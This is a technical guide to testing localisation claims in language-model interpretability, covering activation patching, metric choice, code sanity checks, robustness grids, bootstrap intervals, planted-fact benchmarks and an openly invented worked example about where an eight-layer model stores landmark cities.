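| Intervention | Clean output copied into a run about another landmark |
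| Result that would refute it | Another site of the same size has a clearly larger effect |

The size budget stops a researcher from enlarging the site until the test succeeds. It needs a rule for what to count, because five neurons, five heads and five layers are very different amounts of a model. For a claim about editing, the natural measure is the number of weights the edit is allowed to change.

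The claim also determines which interventions the experiment needs. Kadu and colleagues show that, before scoring any output, researchers can work out which explanations a patching experiment could distinguish. For example, to test whether a head's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes, a researcher has to change the earlier head and take two measurements, one with the later head's clean output and one with its replacement. If the effect stays the same, the difference between these measurements should match the difference when the earlier head is unchanged.

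### Confirm that the model knows the fact

If a model can't correctly answer where the Eiffel Tower is, a patch has no correct answer to restore. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how well each model did each task in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. On the easier set of science exam questions, Llama-3.1 8B scored 93% and GPT-2 small scored 3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so GPT-2 small was probably not answering in the right format. A map of its "science knowledge" based on these questions would mean little.

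The model also has to answer the replacement prompt correctly. If it doesn't give Kyoto as the location of Kinkakuji Temple, the corrupted run provides no stable wrong answer for calculating the logit difference.

Software can do some of this screening. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that grades a dataset green, yellow or red before any circuit search begins. Its checks include whether paired prompts have the same number of tokens, whether the model answers correctly often enough, and whether the logit difference is large enough to measure. In a test on requests that a model should refuse, the length check removed 69 of 334 pairs.

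Removing prompts narrows the claim, so the researcher should report how many were removed and why, and use the same remaining prompts in every setting. If adding noise does not disrupt the model's answers to 40 prompts and the researcher drops them only from the noise condition, noise and token replacement will be compared on different sets of facts.

### Fix the main score and set prompts aside

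A researcher who computes five scores and then picks one can usually find a score that favours the expected layer. Naming the main score in advance prevents this, and the researcher can still report the others. For a claim about how a model predicts Paris rather than Kyoto, a reasonable main score is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the replacement prompt.

The choice of metric depends on what the researcher wants to find. Mueller and colleagues use two scores for circuits because researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One score rewards finding the components that help the model do the task, and the other rewards matching the full model, including the components that hurt its performance.

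It also helps to decide in advance how large an effect would count as success. Kadu and colleagues preregistered two such criteria for their replication on new prompts. The replication met both, but they still call the result exploratory, partly because their analysis of trained models was post hoc.

Researchers should keep some prompts for a final test, because the largest effect in a scan is partly due to chance. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) looked for the place in a model where a cue in the prompt changes the answer. It ran seven patching tests and subtracted the recovery in matched controls from the recovery in cases where the cue had changed the answer. Only the initial scan gave a positive result. Patching the sites it had selected gave a negative result, as did the test on held-out examples.

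### Test the code

Researchers can work out the results of several patches before running them. The tests in this table are for a GPT-style model, where each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

| Test | Expected result | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a clean run's activations into the same clean run | Nothing changes | The code changes something besides the patch |
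| Restore the whole residual stream after one layer, at every position | The clean output returns | Missing or misaligned positions |
| Restore activations before the first corrupted token | Nothing changes | The two prompts are out of step |
| Restore the last layer's output everywhere except the final position | The prediction doesn't change | The code patches or reads the wrong position |

The first test isn't enough alone, because code that never applies the patch also passes it. The second test catches that error.

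*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, reports a version of the first test, in which patching nothing reproduced the original probability exactly. The study also ran every patched prompt from the beginning without cached attention values. If a program reuses values saved before the patch, later tokens may be computed from the old activations, and the patch will seem weaker than it is.

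Logits that should be equal can differ slightly for harmless reasons. For example, low-precision arithmetic may give different results when the batch size changes. The permitted difference should be far smaller than the smallest effect the researcher plans to report.

Researchers should also check a published method's code against its formula. For ROME, multiplying the edited matrix by the key should give the new value. The original code passes this test with the key from the prompt without a prefix, but generally fails it with the average key, which its update also uses. Running the test with both keys would have exposed the mismatch. Researchers can also write a short version directly from the equation and compare it with the original code on several hundred edits. The largest differences matter more than the average, because ROME's averages looked normal even though a few edits left the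 model unusable.

### Vary the settings

For factual recall, researchers could test all 16 combinations of two kinds of corruption, two scores, two window sizes and two directions. Changing one choice at a time would require only five settings, but it would miss cases where, for example, the choice of score affects the result only when the corruption is noise.

The second score needs no extra runs, but the other choices do. Testing 32 layers on 200 prompts takes 6,400 patched runs for each combination of corruption, window and direction. The four combinations with token replacement therefore need 25,600 runs in total, and the four with noise need 256,000 if each uses ten noise draws per prompt.

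Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate exact patching with less compute, but its accuracy varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared its estimates with exact patches in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.097 in π0.5, and the π0.5 figure already excludes the kind of perturbation that gave the worst agreement. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. With or without it, researchers can check the estimates against a sample of exact patches in the model they are studying.

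Researchers should test a continuous setting at more than two values. Méloux and colleagues varied the amplitude of the noise in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2, so a study that used only one amplitude could have missed the unstable range.

Restoring a component and removing it test different claims, so switching from one to the other does more than test robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, considers the evidence for a circuit strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

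### Measure how well the maps agree

Three numbers are useful for comparing two maps, and each can mislead without the others.

- The position of the peak is easy to understand, but it can move between two layers whose effects are almost equal.
- The rank correlation uses every layer. It is 1 if both maps put the layers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It can be low just because the order of the unimportant layers is random.
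- The top-k overlap counts how many of the k strongest layers the maps share, so it depends on k.

An overlap between two sets of layers has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of three layers share 0.28 layers on average in a 32-layer model and 1.1 in an eight-layer model.

The researcher should also report the effect on each prompt, as well as the average with a bootstrap interval. With 200 prompts, the researcher can resample them 1,000 times, each time calculating every layer's average effect and recording which layer has the largest. The middle 95% of a layer's averages gives its interval, and the share of samples in which each layer comes first shows how certain the peak is. If the dataset contains several wordings of each fact, the researcher should resample whole facts, because different wordings of the same fact are not independent evidence.

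To compare two layers, the researcher should bootstrap the per-prompt differences between them, because the layers' separate confidence intervals can overlap even when one layer scores higher on nearly every prompt. Resampling matters more for circuits, whose edges can change a great deal from one resample to the next.

### Use new prompts and random sites

A researcher can use a paraphrase to test a localisation claim in two ways, and should report both results. One is to repeat the search with the new wording and see whether it finds the same site. The other is to keep the original site and see whether it still has an effect with the new wording. Searches for knowledge neurons often find different neurons when the wording changes, but some neurons that a search on one wording misses still affect the model's output for many wordings.

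Testing other facts and tasks shows how specific a site is. Suppose layer 5 matters for recalling the Eiffel Tower's city. Tests on other landmarks, such as the Louvre, show whether the finding extends to cities in general. Tests on another relation for the same landmark, such as the tower's architect, show whether the layer carries the city or some broader description of the subject. An unrelated task shows whether the layer matters whatever the input.

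The located site also has to outperform random sites of the same size and type, since edits at random sites can work as well as edits at located ones. Any edit should be tuned separately for each site. Kadu and colleagues compared each predicted interaction with 200 random directions and checked whether it exceeded 95% of them. A 12-layer model has only eight windows of five consecutive layers, too few for 200 controls, so the researcher should test all eight and report where the chosen window ranks.

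### A worked example

In an invented example, an earlier study of an eight-layer model concluded that MLP layer 4 stores the cities of landmarks. The study corrupted prompts with noise, measured changes in probability and restored layers in windows of three. A researcher tests this claim on 200 pairs of landmarks that the model places in the correct cities. In the main setting, chosen in advance, the researcher corrupts prompts by replacing tokens, measures logit difference and restores one layer at a time. In every setting, the researcher restores clean MLP outputs at the last subject token.

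The next table gives the percentage of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores that each patch recovers. Each window's result appears at its central layer, and the windows centred on layers 1 and 8 contain only two layers.

| Corruption | Score | Layers restored | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Probability | One | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
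| Noise | Probability | Three | 10 | 20 | 31 | 39 | 36 | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| Noise | Logit difference | One | 8 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | Three | 14 | 23 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 22 | 13 | 6 |
| Replacement | Probability | One | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Replacement | Probability | Three | 6 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 24 | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| Replacement | Logit difference | One (main) | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
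| Replacement | Logit difference | Three | 13 | 19 | 16 | 22 | 23 | 18 | 10 | 3 |

The researcher then compares each map with the one from the main setting.

| Corruption | Score | Layers restored | Peak | Rank correlation with main | Top three shared with main |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Probability | One | 4 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Noise | Probability | Three | 4 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | One | 4 | 0.88 | 3 |
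| Noise | Logit difference | Three | 4 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Replacement | Probability | One | 5 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Replacement | Probability | Three | 5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Replacement | Logit difference | One (main) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Replacement | Logit difference | Three | 5 | 0.57 | 2 |

Layer 4 ranks first in all four noise settings but in none of the others, so the original claim holds only in those settings. Layers 4 and 5 rank in the top three in every setting.

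The main setting unexpectedly ranks layer 1 first. In this invented model, layer 1 helps a little on almost every prompt, while layers 4 and 5 help a lot on some. Measuring effects in probability gives extra weight to the large ones and makes the small ones harder to see. Windows also obscure layer 1's effect by spreading it to the neighbouring layer. In the last row of the first table, layer 2 has a larger effect than layer 3, although its effect is smaller when each layer is tested alone. Most of the disagreement in rank comes from layer 1, and leaving it out raises the lowest correlation from 0.45 to 0.93.

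The bootstrap can't separate the top three layers in the main setting. Layer 1 beats layer 5 by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −2 to 4, and layer 5 beats layer 4 by 1 point, with an interval from −1 to 3.

Next, the researcher tries an unrelated task, in which the model gives the opposite of an adjective. Restoring layer 1 recovers 10% of that gap, while restoring layers 4 and 5 recovers 1% each. Layer 1 therefore seems to help with any prompt, so the researcher drops it from the claim. Because the researcher made this decision after seeing the results, they have to disclose that in the report and test the narrower claim on new prompts.

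Restoring layers 4 and 5 together recovers 16% of the logit difference (interval 13% to 19%) on 100 new landmarks in a new wording. The best of the 20 other pairs from layers 2 to 8 is layers 5 and 6, which recovers 14%. The gap between the two pairs is 2 points (interval −1 to 5). On prompts that ask for the same landmarks' architects, restoring layers 4 and 5 recovers 15%.

The researcher can write that, in this model, restoring MLP layers 4 and 5 at the last subject token recovers about 16% of the logit difference between a landmark's city and another landmark's city. They should add that restoring layers 5 and 6 did about as well, and that restoring layers 4 and 5 has a similar effect when the model names the architect. Because the effect isn't specific to layer 4 or to the city, they can't claim that layer 4 stores the city. They also can't claim that the model needs these layers, because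 the grid didn't include removing them from a clean run.

### Plant a fact at a known site

Researchers run all of these tests without knowing where the model stores the fact. To check whether the method itself works, they can train a model to store invented facts in chosen weights and then test whether the method finds those weights.

It may seem easier to take the neurons that an attribution method finds as the correct answer. Boglioni and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a second method would then score well for agreeing with the first, even if both were wrong. They fixed the location before training instead:

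1. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights.
2. They continued training on the profiles and on ordinary text. A text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them.
3. They checked which details the models could recall and whether their general abilities had survived. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a shift of about four percentage points for the larger model on one test.
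4. They checked whether the chosen weights looked unusual. A classifier that tried to pick them out reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing.

The fourth step matters because a method could otherwise find the site from traces of the training procedure.

This design suits methods that rank individual weights. It wouldn't suit causal tracing, because each group's weights are scattered across nearly all the layers, so there is no correct layer to find. A test of causal tracing would have to plant facts in the MLP weights of one or two layers and check whether the map peaks there. It should also include facts that the model learned with all its weights free to change. If the method finds an equally compact site for both kinds of fact, its output is weak evidence of how compactly the model stores them.

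In an earlier study, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) used two benchmarks to test localisation methods on texts that models had memorised word for word. In the injection benchmark, they trained only selected neurons on a text and tested whether the methods could find those neurons. In the deletion benchmark, they switched off the neurons that a method had found for a naturally memorised text. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the methods that Chang and colleagues compared, which included zeroing neurons, integrated gradients and two methods based on pruning.

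The methods could find neurons that contributed to the model's memory of a text, but *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes that removing them often damaged its memory of other texts too. The two benchmarks ranked the methods in mostly the same order, which is some evidence that tests on planted memories are relevant to natural ones. However, Boglioni and colleagues note that the injection benchmark trained the selected neurons without any ordinary text, and accept that ordinary models may not store memories very locally.

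### What benchmarks and toolkits offer

Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods under the same conditions. Each prompt comes with fixed replacement prompts, so differences between methods' results can't come from corrupting the input differently. Researchers develop a method on public data, then submit the result for scoring on a private test set. For the task with John and Mary, the private set contains new names and objects. The other three tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and science exam questions, and only the science questions depend on what the model knows about the world.

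They score a circuit relative to an empty one:

faithfulness = (circuit's LD − LD with everything ablated) / (full model's LD − LD with everything ablated)

LD is the logit difference. They calculate this for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. Their first score is the area under the resulting curve, and their second is the area between the curve and 1. This removes the need to choose one circuit size, but it requires choosing how much weight to give each size. As they define the area, circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the range, while circuits with less than 1% account for a hundredth. A researcher interested in small circuits should look at the curve itself.

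In MIB, the best methods for locating circuits were attribution patching and methods that learn which components to keep. A separate track compared ways of finding a particular variable inside an activation. Features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of many learned features, did no better there than ordinary neurons. MIB also includes a model trained to use a known circuit, so researchers can count correct edges directly.

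CircuitKIT applies several of these checks to a single circuit. Seth and colleagues tried it on the John and Mary task and on completing year ranges, using six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

| Check | Range over the 12 combinations |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness with activations from another prompt outside the circuit | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Faithfulness with zeros outside the circuit | 0.24 to 1.00 |
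| Average overlap between circuits from three samples of prompts | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| Score relative to a random circuit of equal size | 1.2 to 7.2 times as high, where a ratio was possible |

The overlaps are high partly because the circuits were large. In Llama-3.2-1B, each circuit contained 371 of the model's 528 heads and MLP layers, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54. The observed overlap on the task with John and Mary was 0.83, which is well above chance but would be stronger evidence if the circuits were small. There were also only three samples.

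In a comparison of six search methods on GPT-2 small, one method's circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.89 when activations outside it were replaced with those from another prompt, and 1.00 when they were replaced with zeros. Yet its 15 strongest components included none of the 15 heads in the previously published circuit. A circuit can therefore pass both faithfulness tests without matching the accepted explanation.

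### How the checks can mislead

Settings can agree because they share a flaw. All eight rows of the worked example use the same prompts, the same code and the last subject token, so a mistake in any of these would affect every row. The settings may also share an untested assumption, for example that the patch doesn't activate a normally idle route. *Position* examined ten interpretability studies closely and another 30 from their abstracts, and found no section devoted to such assumptions. Varying the scores won't expose a shared assumption, but a different kind of intervention or a model with planted facts might.

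Results can also disagree because they answer different questions. Seth and colleagues used ten methods to rank the parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and removed the lowest-ranked 30%. They measured the faithfulness of each method's circuits by replacing activations outside the circuit with ones from another prompt. The methods that scored best tended to keep less of the model's accuracy on a reading task (a rank correlation of −0.78). When they reduced the numerical precision of low-ranked parts instead of removing them, that score didn't predict accuracy, but faithfulness measured by replacing activations with zeros did. A ranking that is useful for explaining a behaviour can therefore be a bad guide to what to delete, and averaging the results would hide this.

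A large grid also gives a researcher more results to choose from. If 16 independent settings each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 56%. That chance is lower when the settings share prompts, but the temptation to report only the favourable results is the same. Publishing the results for every setting, with the main one marked, lets readers see how much the claim depends on the choice of setting. If the full grid would take too much compute, a smaller grid chosen in advance is better evidence than the best results from a larger one.
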